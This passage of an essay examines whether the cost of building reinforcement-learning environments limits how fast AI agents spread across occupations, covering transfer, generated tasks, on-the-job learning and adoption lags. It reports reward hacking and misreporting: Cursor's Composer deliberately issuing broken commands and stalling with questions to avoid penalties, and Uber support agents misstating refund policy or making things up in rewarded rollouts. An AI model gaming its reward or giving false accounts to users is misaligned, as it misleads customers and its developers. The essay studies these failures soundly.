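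*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four, each with one original question and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times.

The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The team also calculated a stricter score, the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The best five models averaged 85.8% on this score. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 91.2% of the questions correctly on a single try, but its stricter score was only 63.0%.

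When one of the 12 best models made any mistake in a group, it usually had trouble with only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly every time. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. A model that seems to have a skill can fail on a very similar question. This matters for P1, which is about doing a job reliably, because transfer could raise an agent's average score in an occupation and still leave gaps that nobody finds until the agent makes a mistake at work.

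The models' accuracy also varied by subject. Mistakes in visual perception, such as misjudging a direction or miscounting objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers. On the original questions, the models were right 98% of the time in mathematics and rule-following but only 83% of the time in vision. People, by contrast, did better on vision than on mathematics. Letting Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer raised its strict score by 42.4 points in mathematics but only 3.1 points in vision.

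The exam probably makes models' abilities look more uneven than they generally are, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had got wrong. Vision may also be a special case, because good visual material is scarce in pretraining data. Still, excellent mathematical ability has clearly not been enough to make these models reliable at interpreting images.

### Why correlated scores can't settle the question

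The same exam could also be evidence for wide transfer, because models that do well in one subject tend to do well in the others. Across the 18 models, the correlation between the strict scores in mathematics and vision is about 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Exceptions include GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which both scored 93.3% in mathematics but 67.9% and 47.9%, respectively, in vision.

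A high correlation is what one would expect if practice in one subject improved the others. But it is also what one would expect if there were no transfer at all and developers simply bought more training material for every subject at once. A simple model of an agent's score in legal work shows the problem:

score = *k* + *b* × *L* + *c* × *A*

Suppose an agent's score on legal work is *k* + *bL* + *cA*, where *k* is the score without any of this training, *L* is the amount of legal training and *A* is the amount of accounting training. The effect of legal training is *b*, and the transfer from accounting to law is *c*. If every developer buys equal amounts of both, then *L* = *A* = *x*, and the score becomes *k* + (*b* + *c*) × *x*. Published scores can then be used to estimate only the sum of *b* and *c*. If the sum is 10, transfer could account for all of the improvement, half of it or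 none.

Developers train models on many subjects at once. The most recent public description of NVIDIA's method, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), lists office work, software engineering, search, mathematics, science, safety and several other areas in a single stage of RL. A model trained this way may improve at office work because it trained on mathematics or because it practised office work.

Besides its large coding run, Xiaomi trained separate specialist models for areas such as search, coding, tool use and mathematics. It then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists could do. That model's score rose from 89.3 to 94.1 on a mathematics contest, from 67.8 to 73.4 on SWE-bench Verified and from 42.5 to 45.4 on a test of web search. These gains don't show that the model became more capable in general, because it had a specialist to learn from in each area.

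Larger models and better pretraining also raise scores in many subjects at once, which increases the correlation even if RL in one subject does not improve performance in others. A later section covers how much of recent progress comes from pretraining.

Measuring *c* requires changing the amount of accounting practice while keeping the amount of legal practice the same. Xi and colleagues did something similar with their five small environments, and DeepSeek did so with types of tasks. Zeng and colleagues' collection would make the same experiment possible for occupations. A developer could train one model on all 612 occupations and another on about 550 of them, with the same total number of tasks, and compare the two on the occupations the second model never practised. If the second model did almost as well, developers would have little reason to build material for each occupation separately.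 If it did no better than an untrained model, P2 would look right, and the cost would depend largely on the number of occupations.

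## Automated environment building and learning on the job

Even if every occupation needs its own training material, people may not have to build all of it. If programs or language models can produce good environments and tasks, the cost could fall quickly, and P4 would be false. Agents might also learn a job by doing it, as new employees do. Developers would then have much less to build for each occupation, which would undermine P2.

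### Environments generated by rules

The cheapest generator is an ordinary program that follows fixed rules. *PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Saravana Selvam et al., 2026) used one to train search agents, which answer a question by looking up several facts in turn. The program invents people, links them as relatives and friends, and writes an article about each from a template. It then produces questions that take up to seven steps from one person to the next, such as "Who is the sister of the friend of Alice's parent?" The program gets each answer from a formal query to its own records, so nobody has to write or check it.

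The agent starts with only the question. Each search returns three articles, and the agent can search repeatedly before it answers. Its reward is an F1 score, which falls if the answer leaves out something correct or includes something wrong.

The team used GRPO to train four small models, none larger than 7 billion parameters, on about 55,000 of these questions. They then tested the models on six sets of questions based on Wikipedia. Every model improved on all six, even though nothing in the fictional worlds was true of the real one. These are the F1 scores of the largest model:

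| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 44.2 | 64.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 29.1 | 66.7 |
| MuSiQue | 24.5 | 44.7 |
| SynthWorlds-RM | 23.6 | 39.1 |
| SynthWorlds-SM | 15.6 | 40.6 |
| FRAMES | 16.2 | 35.4 |

Kabra and colleagues also trained the models on the same number of real questions, which people had written or curated from the 2018 version of Wikipedia. On the first three tests, which use that same version, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 30.8 with no training, 52.2 after training on the fictional questions and 56.7 after training on the real ones. The free fictional questions therefore gave 83% of the gain that the real ones did. On the other three tests, which draw on newer versions of Wikipedia, this model did better after training on the fictional questions than on the real ones.

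The two SynthWorlds tests suggest why. They contain the same questions, but one uses real names and the other invented ones, so a model that relies on remembered facts does better on the one with real names. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored about 8 points higher with real names. Training on real questions widened the gap to 11 points, and training on fictional ones, which the model has to answer by searching rather than from memory, removed it.

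However, harder questions did not always help. In one variant, the program added details, such as a hobby, about the people in the chain. The models learned to paste the whole question into the search bar, because a rare hobby was often enough to bring up the right article. They stopped breaking questions into steps and did worse on real questions. A person had to notice the fault and trace it to the generator, where a single mistake can spoil thousands of tasks.

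Once somebody has written the rules, generating more questions costs nothing, but the developer still pays for the rollouts. Rules also work only where a program can compute the right answer, which covers looking up facts, solving puzzles and planning a route within a budget, but not judging a legal brief. So rule-made environments could supply practice in general skills that many office jobs need, like searching, but the developer would still have to buy the rest or generate it in some other way.

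### Tasks written by language models

A language model can write tasks for work that no simple set of rules describes. DeepSeek's agent wrote thousands of such tasks, along with their solutions and verifiers. Knowing whether the tasks are sound is much harder. Kabra and colleagues list eight systems that use language models to generate training material for agents. Six also rely at least partly on a language model to decide what counts as correct, and the other two check by running programs.

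When the same kind of model writes both the question and the answer, it can make matching errors in the two. It may also reproduce questions from the tests that developers later use to measure progress. Kabra and colleagues warn that the model's ability limits how hard the tasks can be.

Developers can filter out some bad tasks automatically, as DeepSeek did by discarding those that its model never solved. This removes tasks with a missing file or an impossible requirement, but it also removes sound tasks that are too hard for the current model. It doesn't remove tasks whose verifier accepts wrong answers, because the model can pass those easily.

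Paying an expert to look for these faults can cancel most of the saving. Suppose a model writes a task for almost nothing and an expert spends two hours checking it at $100 an hour. The task then costs $200, the bottom of the usual range for tasks made by people. If half the tasks fail the check, each usable one costs $400. Using a model to write tasks therefore lowers the price substantially only if checking them becomes cheaper too.

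### Environments made from existing software

Developers can avoid part of this problem by starting from software that already works. A real program shows how a copy of it should behave, and a public code repository contains bugs along with its maintainers' fixes and tests. DeepSeek extracted more than 24,000 coding tasks from GitHub this way. Most other occupations don't leave a similar record of problems, solutions and tests.

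A company can still build a simulated copy of its own workplace. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam et al., 2026) describes how Uber did this for customer support. An agent can look up customers, orders, past conversations and company policies. It can also issue refunds, send replacements and lock accounts it suspects of fraud. The verifier compares these actions with a correct set that people prepared.

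Scoring only this outcome rewarded a lot of bad work. In about 40% of the rollouts that earned a reward, the agent had misrepresented a constraint, and in about 3.8% it had made something up. For example, a customer might get the right refund but a false account of the refund policy. Arora and colleagues therefore added checks for forbidden values, unnecessary new records, and statements that don't match what the agent's tools returned.

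Uber knows its own policies and tools, but people still had to write many of the tests. Arora and colleagues say that writing difficult cases by hand is error-prone and a bottleneck. They plan to generate hard variants automatically by introducing failures and ambiguity and removing data, and to have experts check whether the environments are realistic and solvable.

Developers have probably already automated much of the work elsewhere. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) puts the current scale of agent training at about a million environments. Building a million single-task environments separately, at $200 to $2,000 each, would cost $200 million to $2 billion. The richest developers could pay that, but they would have little reason to when a program can turn one environment into hundreds of variants.

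### Greenblatt's case against a sudden threshold

In his 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt argued that the cost would fall gradually as models improve. Some people instead expect it to collapse once models can build high-quality environments by themselves. Greenblatt reasoned that models will be able to help people build mediocre environments before they can build good ones alone, and that each improvement will make the builders a little faster. He accepted that models making their own training material could eventually speed up progress, but he expected this effect to grow gradually too.

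Developments since then mostly fit his description. People designed the processes that produced DeepSeek's travel-planning tasks and Chi and colleagues' spreadsheet tasks, and models did much of the labour.

Greenblatt also roughly guessed how capable a model would have to be to build environments mostly on its own. He guessed that human engineers need a few days to make a good new class of environments, and that a model would therefore need a time horizon of at least 24 hours at 80% reliability. This means it could complete tasks that take a person 24 hours with 80% reliability. He expected models to reach that level in perhaps three years, or around 2028.

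Leading models in late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Models may therefore reach his threshold of completing 24-hour tasks 80% of the time well before 2028. However, 24 hours of work is three ordinary working days, and current models may finish day-long tasks less than 80% of the time.

Environments are also harder to score than the results of most software tasks. A verifier can run without errors and still reward the wrong behaviour. A developer that wanted to train a model to build better environments could score each one by training a second model in it and measuring the improvement, but this takes a lot of compute. If each of these training runs used two chips for two days, which was Kabra and colleagues' computing budget, scoring 64 attempts at building one environment would take 6,144 chip-hours. Other tests, such as having other models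 look for ways to cheat, need less compute but measure only part of what makes an environment useful.

Greenblatt's argument is about the speed of AI progress in general rather than the price of training material, which is the subject of P4. That price could fall by 90% over a few years without any sudden threshold, which would be enough to make training agents for many small occupations affordable.

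### Patel's dilemma

If agents could learn at work, there would be less reason to build all this material in advance. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel used this possibility to argue that people who expect human-level AI soon should not be so enthusiastic about training with environments. His argument has four premises:

- Developers are spending heavily to build skills into models one by one.
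- Models either will soon learn on the job as people do, or they won't.
- If they will, building the skills in beforehand is pointless.
- If they won't, human-level AI is not near.

Patel defines human-level AI as a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. People don't need to practice with every piece of software they might use, so he sees the labs' purchases of Excel and browser environments as evidence that they don't expect their models to learn on the job soon.

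The spending is real, although Amodei says Anthropic does it for a different reason, to help its models generalise. The second premise is harder to defend because it leaves out partial success. Patel himself expects on-the-job learning to improve gradually, as models' use of examples in a prompt did. He predicted that a lab would release an early version within about a year, and that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. For most of that time, agents would learn some things on the job and still benefit from skills that developers had built in.

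The third premise also depends on how soon the training material will become obsolete. A developer that would recover the cost of training material for human resources specialists in 66 days should buy it even if it expects the material to be obsolete in two years.

Patel considers whether a lab could use its current methods to build a superhuman AI researcher, then have millions of copies work out how to make models learn from experience. He finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has occupied people for decades. He adds that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make a consultant's slides. A commenter under the essay answers that such systems would only have to speed up the usual research process, and might do the remaining 5 to 15 years of work in 1 to 3. A simpler explanation for teaching models to make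 slides is that customers will pay for them while the research continues.

### Building in common skills once

Another reply is that teaching a skill once during training is cheaper than having every copy of the model learn it again for every user. Kourabi and Patel, for example, describe website copies that cost $20,000 each. If 10,000 employers each had to spend even an hour teaching an agent to use the same website, they would spend 10,000 hours on something the developer could have supplied for about $20,000.

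Companies can teach a new accountant to use spreadsheets, but they prefer to hire one who already knows how. An agent that learned on the job as well as a person does would therefore still be more valuable with common skills built in.

Patel agrees about browsers and terminals, but not about knowledge specific to one workplace, such as how the laboratory prepares slides. So this reply refutes his third premise for common skills but not for skills that only one employer needs.

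### Learning from the context

The commenter also suggests that models may be able to learn on the job without changing their weights. A model already adapts to what is in its context, the text and other material it can use while working. After enough practice in different environments, an agent might be able to figure out how an unfamiliar workplace operates and save notes in files that later copies can read. If this worked well enough, the model would have learned how to learn by training on the material that Patel considers a sign of poor learning.

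*PhantomEnvironments* gives a small example of this. Kabra and colleagues put the trained models into newly generated worlds where all the people and relationships were new. The models did as well there as in their training world, and only slightly worse in a world ten times as large. The Qwen models also searched more when a question required more steps. The models had learned a method for finding things out. However, the new worlds had the same kinds of articles and relationships as the old one, which makes them much easier to adapt to than a new employer.

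Experienced people disagree about how far this can go. Ashvin Nair, who leads model development at the coding company Cursor, told Latent Space in 2025 that RL does not generalise beyond its training distribution, so developers have to add economically useful tasks to it. Millidge, who had compared expert-made training data to expert systems a year earlier, was more optimistic in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. He said that RL already produces some generalisation in practice, and he thought models were unlikely to stay good only at what people had put into an environment.

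Patel doubts that notes can replace learning. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), he imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each one tries to play, writes down what she learned and hands the notes to the next. No student will play well on her first try, however long the line, because the skill has to accumulate in somebody's brain.

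The saxophone example favours his argument because playing depends on movements that people can hardly describe. But much of what a new employee learns is easy to write down, such as who approves an invoice or which customer wants a phone call before a delivery. Notes would help less with deciding whether a dot is a macrophage. An agent could keep labelled pictures too, but it would still need to see the relevant difference in them, and the uneven results on *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that current models often don't.

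Researchers could test this reply by putting two versions of a model, one trained in far more environments than the other, into a simulated company that neither has seen. If the broadly trained version does better on its first assignment, its skills have transferred. If it also improves faster over fifty assignments, with both versions' weights unchanged, the training has made it better at learning on the job.

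### Learning as a group

The commenter also suggests comparing a person with a whole population of agents. Even if agents needed 1,000 times as much data as a person to become good at something, tens of thousands of copies could collect that data at once. The group could also decide which skills were missing, build environments for those skills and train the next version. It could then learn a new job faster than a person does, even though each copy would learn slowly.

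In terms of hours, this idea looks feasible when many employers have the same job. If a person learns a job in 160 hours, the agents need 160,000 hours of experience, which 10,000 copies could collect in 16 hours each. Even an occupation as small as geography might provide enough. If an agent worked alongside each of the 1,400 American geographers, each agent would need about 114 hours, or about three working weeks.

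This approach doesn't work for one laboratory's method of preparing slides. A single full-time position provides about 2,000 hours of experience a year, so collecting 160,000 hours would take 80 years. The group could instead simulate the laboratory, but that would succeed only if it could build the simulation automatically and cheaply. The commenter says agents could not learn to win a war this way either, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

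This reply casts doubt on Patel's fourth premise. A population of slow learners could automate a large share of common work even if none of them learns the way a person does. Whether they could automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs depends on how much of each job is specific to one employer.

Patel and Millidge have discussed a similar setup, in which specialised agents bring what they learn at work back to a central model. Patel expects diminishing returns. The first 1,000 consulting agents would each learn a lot, but the millionth would probably see little that the others had missed.

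### How much data people and models need

The commenter's factor of 1,000 is only an example, and Patel thinks the real gap may be far larger. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 210 million words over 18 years at 16 waking hours a day. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls this close to a millionfold difference, though 10 trillion tokens is about 50,000 times what a person gets and 100 trillion is about 500,000 times.

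Patel's comparison with driving gives a smaller gap. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, after 16 years of experience of how objects move. Even counting those 16 years, he estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

Patel then answers several objections. The first, a common one, is that evolution might have given humans the equivalent of pretraining. He replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1% or 2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. He concludes that evolution could have supplied a good way of learning but not the learned knowledge itself.

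Counting everything people see, hear and feel, and not just words, might raise their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Patel replies that blind and deaf people miss much of this input and are just as intelligent.

The objection with the most mathematics behind it is that larger models learn more from the same data. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, while Patel puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, so perhaps they only need to grow. He answers with the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind published in 2022:

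*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*L* is the model's prediction error on text, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the amount of training data. *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to their experiments. A bigger model reduces only the middle term. If *N* were infinite, that term would vanish, and the developer could use less data until the last term had grown by the same amount. For a model whose size and data were balanced to make the best use of its computing power, the developer could divide the data by

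(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The original values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 give about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. So if his estimate of the gap is right, an infinitely large model of the current kind would still need thousands of times as much data as a person. But the law describes how well models predict text, and may not hold for how quickly they learn a job.

Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at the AI company Baseten, accepts Patel's figure but not his conclusion. In *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, he objects that the figure measures "the wrong loop". He grants that the training that produces a model is extremely wasteful, but argues that what matters at work is how much information the finished model needs to handle something new. He says it can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the instructions once.

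Patel anticipated part of this when he wrote that an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language, but a pretrained model still needs large amounts of expert material for each additional skill. Mercor's experiment supports him, since a pretrained model still failed most of the test after practising on about 2,000 expert tasks. O'Neill's point is stronger when the new material fits in the model's context. Current models learn much faster from context than through changes to their weights, but what they learn from context is lost when it ends unless somebody saves it.

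Counting data can also mislead, because some data teaches much more about the job than other data. If a model succeeds in a quarter of its attempts, each pass-or-fail score carries about 0.8 bits of information, so 64 rollouts yield about 52 bits, although they may contain millions of tokens. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), Millidge argues that RL can work with so little information because every bit concerns success at the task, whereas pretraining provides vastly more information but most of it concerns which word comes next. This explains why RL is worth doing, but it doesn't reduce the number of rollouts that a model needs, so Patel's practical complaint still applies.

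### What deployed agents learn from their users

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of RL, thinks developers should stop trying to anticipate everything. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his former student Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep learning from its own experience. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents. *PhantomEnvironments* shows that synthetic practice can at least teach useful search habits, but Sutton and Javed's argument applies well to a particular employer's customers and routines, which no outside developer can know in advance.

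Cursor already trains its coding model, Composer, on real use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulated coding environments reproduce the computer well but not the user. Cursor therefore collects billions of tokens from real sessions with Composer and turns users' reactions into rewards. It updates the weights, tests the new version for regressions, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

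To measure the benefit, Cursor gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5. With the improved version, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. These gains are modest and required a very large number of users.

Training on real use didn't prevent reward hacking. Cursor originally discarded rollouts in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by deliberately issuing a broken command when it was likely to fail a task. Later, it began to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues think such tricks are harder to get away with in real use, where people complain, but engineers still had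 to find and fix each one.

The users supply the tasks and much of the scoring for free, so this kind of learning could replace some paid expert work. Patel expects labs to compete for it, for example by offering discounts to companies that let a model train on their sessions, or by withholding their best models from companies that refuse. But an agent has to be useful before anyone will employ it, so developers still need enough training material to get it that far. And while users can judge a code edit within an hour, a geographer might not find out for months whether an agent's analysis was any good.

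Cursor gives every user the same updated model. Jackson and colleagues say only that they are exploring models that learn one company's habits. Some start-ups have made this their main goal. The founders of Engram, interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, want to train a team's knowledge into a model's weights so that the model knows the company as well as an employee who has worked there for several years.

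### Forgetting and the cost of personal models

The main technical obstacle to such a model is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores what it has learned across many shared weights, so changing them to add something new can overwrite something old. People usually forget more gradually. Researchers first saw catastrophic forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that it remains a problem in today's large language models.

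O'Neill discussed the problem on Patel's podcast in September 2026 with Millidge and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. A Chinese account of the conversation by 张, *我们距离RSI还有多远* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"), summarises O'Neill's experience with models that keep learning one company's work. After hundreds of small updates, the models begin to lose general abilities they learned earlier. This happens with both supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model corrects the model's own attempts in detail. RL changes the weights much less, so it preserves more of these abilities but adds little new knowledge.

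Schulman's company has had some success with a single round of this. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, trained an assistant on internal company knowledge, which damaged behaviour it had learned before, then recovered that behaviour with on-policy distillation. Repairing the model once is a much easier test than the hundreds of updates O'Neill described.

Millidge sees a general conflict between learning new things and retaining old ones. He said that a model trained indefinitely from the same starting point eventually stops improving, which is why developers still train new base models. Schulman pointed out another drawback of RL, which is that it narrows the range of what a model produces. Its stories, for instance, return to the same themes and character names.

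None of the three treats forgetting as permanent. They expect developers to release updated models every week, then every day and finally every hour, at which point continual learning would be solved in practice. Sutton is even more confident and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with a modified training algorithm he and his colleagues developed. He has not yet shown this with a model as large as today's commercial ones.

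Even if that problem were solved, the cost of running a separate model for each customer would remain. A chip works efficiently when it processes many requests with the same weights at once. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 should handle more than 2,400 requests at a time, and that someone running a personal version alone might pay over 100 times as much for the same output. A large company could have enough requests to run its own version efficiently. A small laboratory would probably have to settle for a low-rank adapter, a small set of weights added to a shared model, provided the adapter can hold what the laboratory needs to teach it.

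## Telling missing skills from slow adoption

P5, the claim that the pace of building sets the pace of deployment, is true only if employers would use agents that could do the work. But employers may also be slow to adopt agents that can already do it. An outsider would see hardly any agents in the occupation in either case, though cheaper training material would help only if agents lack the skills.

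### Two delays and their traces

Organisations start using agents for a kind of work after two delays. The first lasts until some agent can do the work reliably, and part of it is spent building the training material. The second, the adoption lag, lasts from then until organisations use the agent. Suppose agents can first process insurance claims reliably in 2028, and most insurers use them by 2033. If cheaper training material made the agents ready in 2027, insurers might switch a year earlier. But if they were waiting for their regulator, they might still switch in 2033.

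The two delays should leave different traces.

| | If skills are missing | If adoption is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Where agents are common | In occupations for which developers built training material | In firms with few rules and quick approval, whatever the occupation |
| When an employer tries an agent | It makes too many mistakes | It does the work, but the employer still makes little use of it |
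| When a much better model comes out | Use rises within months | Use hardly changes |

The first row is hard to check because developers keep their purchases secret and tend to buy for occupations that employers want to automate anyway. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found slightly fewer job openings in occupations that are easy to train agents for, which fits the middle column, but only weakly. Trials by employers and clients are more informative because they show whether an agent can do the work when somebody wants to use it.

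### The skilled immigrant

Dwarkesh Patel thinks the skills are missing. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he calls the slow-diffusion explanation "cope for missing capabilities". He takes his main argument from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who says that highly skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants manage to enter an economy immediately, and that human-level AI will be able to do whatever they do.

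Patel expects such an AI to have an easier start than a person. It could read a company's entire Slack and Drive in minutes and acquire the skills of copies already working there. Hiring a stranger is risky, but an employer that has vetted one copy can start another. Companies hire people all the time, so Patel concludes that they would spend trillions of dollars a year on AI labour if it were as good as human labour. He put the labs' revenue at four orders of magnitude below the tens of trillions that knowledge workers earn.

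That gap has since narrowed. Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 is about $33 billion a year, or one six-hundredth of $20 trillion. Revenue also understates how much work agents do. If customers pay a tenth of what the work is worth to them, $33 billion pays for $330 billion of work, which is still a small share of $20 trillion. The growth could come from better skills, customers starting to use skills that models already had, or both.

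Byrnes's claim is narrower than Patel's, since it concerns how fast a future human-level AI would spread. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, Byrnes (2025) uses "human-level AI" to mean a system that can found and run companies, do research and learn new skills by itself. He says that no such system exists and that a current language model asked to run a company for years would "crash and burn".

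Patel infers from slow adoption that today's systems are not human-like, because a human-like system would spread quickly. This inference is sound, but an agent can fall well short of a skilled person and still be able to do half of a bookkeeper's work. If employers don't use it for that work, adoption is lagging behind its skills, and the comparison with immigrants doesn't rule this out.

The comparison also relies on an unusual kind of immigrant. A reader commenting on *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI*, a 2024 essay on the history of technology, points out that a banker with an international reputation may soon run an important trading desk in a new country, but that most immigrants start far below that level. They can find odd jobs quickly. Agents, too, may do simple work for a company long before anyone trusts them with its accounts.

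### Engines, motors and clinical trials

The essay itself predicts that the transition to AI will take decades, as earlier transitions did. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, but factories took more than fifty years to adopt engines widely, steamships and locomotives took about a century, and farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years after his invention.

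The engines' limitations caused much of that delay. Newcomen's engine could pump water but couldn't turn a wheel smoothly, and it burned so much fuel that it was economical mainly at coal mines. Later steam engines were still too heavy for most farms. These limitations correspond to missing skills in AI agents, so the history of steam supports Patel at least as much as it supports people who blame slow organisations.

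Electric motors are a better example of an adoption lag. They took about fifty years to transform factories, partly because owners gained little by replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor. To gain more, they had to give each machine its own motor and rearrange the machines to suit the flow of work, instead of lining them up along a central shaft.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect this kind of delay to matter most. They take AI seriously as a transformative technology and think its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than its capabilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They start their analysis from this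 delay and then ask how to make the trials faster.

A brilliant immigrant chemist couldn't shorten a clinical trial either, so P5 fails for new drugs even if P1 to P4 are all true.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that skills are missing. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading agents. They and Patel can therefore agree on much about the current state of agents, but they disagree about what would happen if agents had all the skills of a good employee.

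### Liability, data, licences and redesign

One way to judge that disagreement is to ask of each obstacle whether it would also hold up a skilled person.

**Licensing** would slow adoption even if agents had the necessary skills. A surgeon who moves to another country may wait years for permission to operate, however good she is. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on legal advice from AI, which would keep a competent agent away from clients. Better training can't remove such a ban, although evidence of competence may persuade lawmakers to lift it.

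**Liability** is a bigger obstacle for agents than for people. An agent has no licence to lose if it makes a serious mistake, as a doctor does, so a hospital that relies on an agent has to agree with the developer on who pays for its mistakes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor name safety as a major reason why AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic, which failed in hospitals.

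Hospitals that had waited before buying Epic's tool would have looked slow to adopt AI, but they would have been right to doubt its skills. Part of any adoption lag is the time employers need to find out whether an agent is good enough. Developers could shorten that time with better training material and stricter tests, so the delays from missing skills and slow adoption are not fully independent.

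**Access to data** should favour agents, if Patel is right about how fast they can read a company's files. But a new employee gets a password on the first day and can ask colleagues for anything else, while an agent needs somebody to decide which files it may see. A law firm, for example, may not want to show its clients' papers to an outside company's model. When an agent overlooks a special discount for one customer, it may have lacked access to the file or the judgement to look for it. The employer can find out which by granting access and running the task again.

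**Redesign of work** depends most on how complete the agent's skills are. An immigrant accountant takes over an existing job without the employer having to reorganize the work. If an agent can do only 60% of that job, the employer has to separate out that 60%, give the rest to somebody and decide who checks the agent's part.

Another reader of the essay on big transitions describes a case that required no redesign. He wanted decorative initial letters for the website Gwern.net and was asking artists about prices and schedules. When image generators became good enough, he stopped looking for artists that same night. He needed no licence and had no colleagues to persuade, and the program could do everything he would have hired an artist to do. Most jobs mix many such tasks with other work, so employers may put off redesigning a job until agents can do nearly all of it. A few missing skills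 could then delay the use of many skills that agents already have.

### The Remote Labor Index

A test that leaves out licences, office politics and redesign would show how much of the delay comes from missing skills. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) came close to such a test by giving agents 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, including product designs, architectural drawings, video animations and data analysis. Most of the projects came from workers on Upwork, an online marketplace. The median project took its freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the most expensive cost more than $10,000.

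The agent receives the client's brief and the input files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The team first tried detailed rubrics, but work could satisfy a rubric and still fall below professional standards, especially in design.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Those six were worth $1,720 of the total $143,991, or 1.2%. The agents did best at editing audio, making logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts. On other kinds of work, many failures were basic. Evaluators found corrupted files in 17.6% of the submissions and incomplete work in 35.7%, such as an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes.

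Employers' habits or regulations cannot explain these results, because the clients only had to accept or reject a file. For this kind of freelance work, Patel was right at the end of 2025 that the skills were missing.

The scores then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with the data company Scale AI, scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 16.1% in July 2026, according to the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan's *AI打工大排行* (2026). In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, or about 99 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

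A client could still have good reason to ignore an agent with a score of 41.3%. Suppose she tries the agent first, at $150 per attempt, and hires a freelancer whenever it fails. For a $200 project, her expected cost is

$150 + 0.587 × $200 = $267,

so she would do better to hire the freelancer straight away. The agent pays only for projects above about $363, even before she counts her time for checking its work. The $150 was the limit on spending per project for Fable 5 in July, so the true cost may be lower. At $50, the limit for the other models in that round, the threshold falls to $121. Low use on small projects would then reflect price and reliability, and not a client set in her ways.

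The index also leaves out a lot of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, where agents would probably do worse. They also excluded back-end programming, where agents might do better, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on the web platform.

### What the rise says about bought training data

The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is not strong evidence for P1, because it can't be attributed solely to developers buying training material for design and video work in 2026. Other changes that require no training data could also have contributed. For the July round, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that opens the files, checks them against the brief as a demanding client would, and sends the work back until it passes or the money runs out. The agents also had 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip and tools for operating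 a computer.

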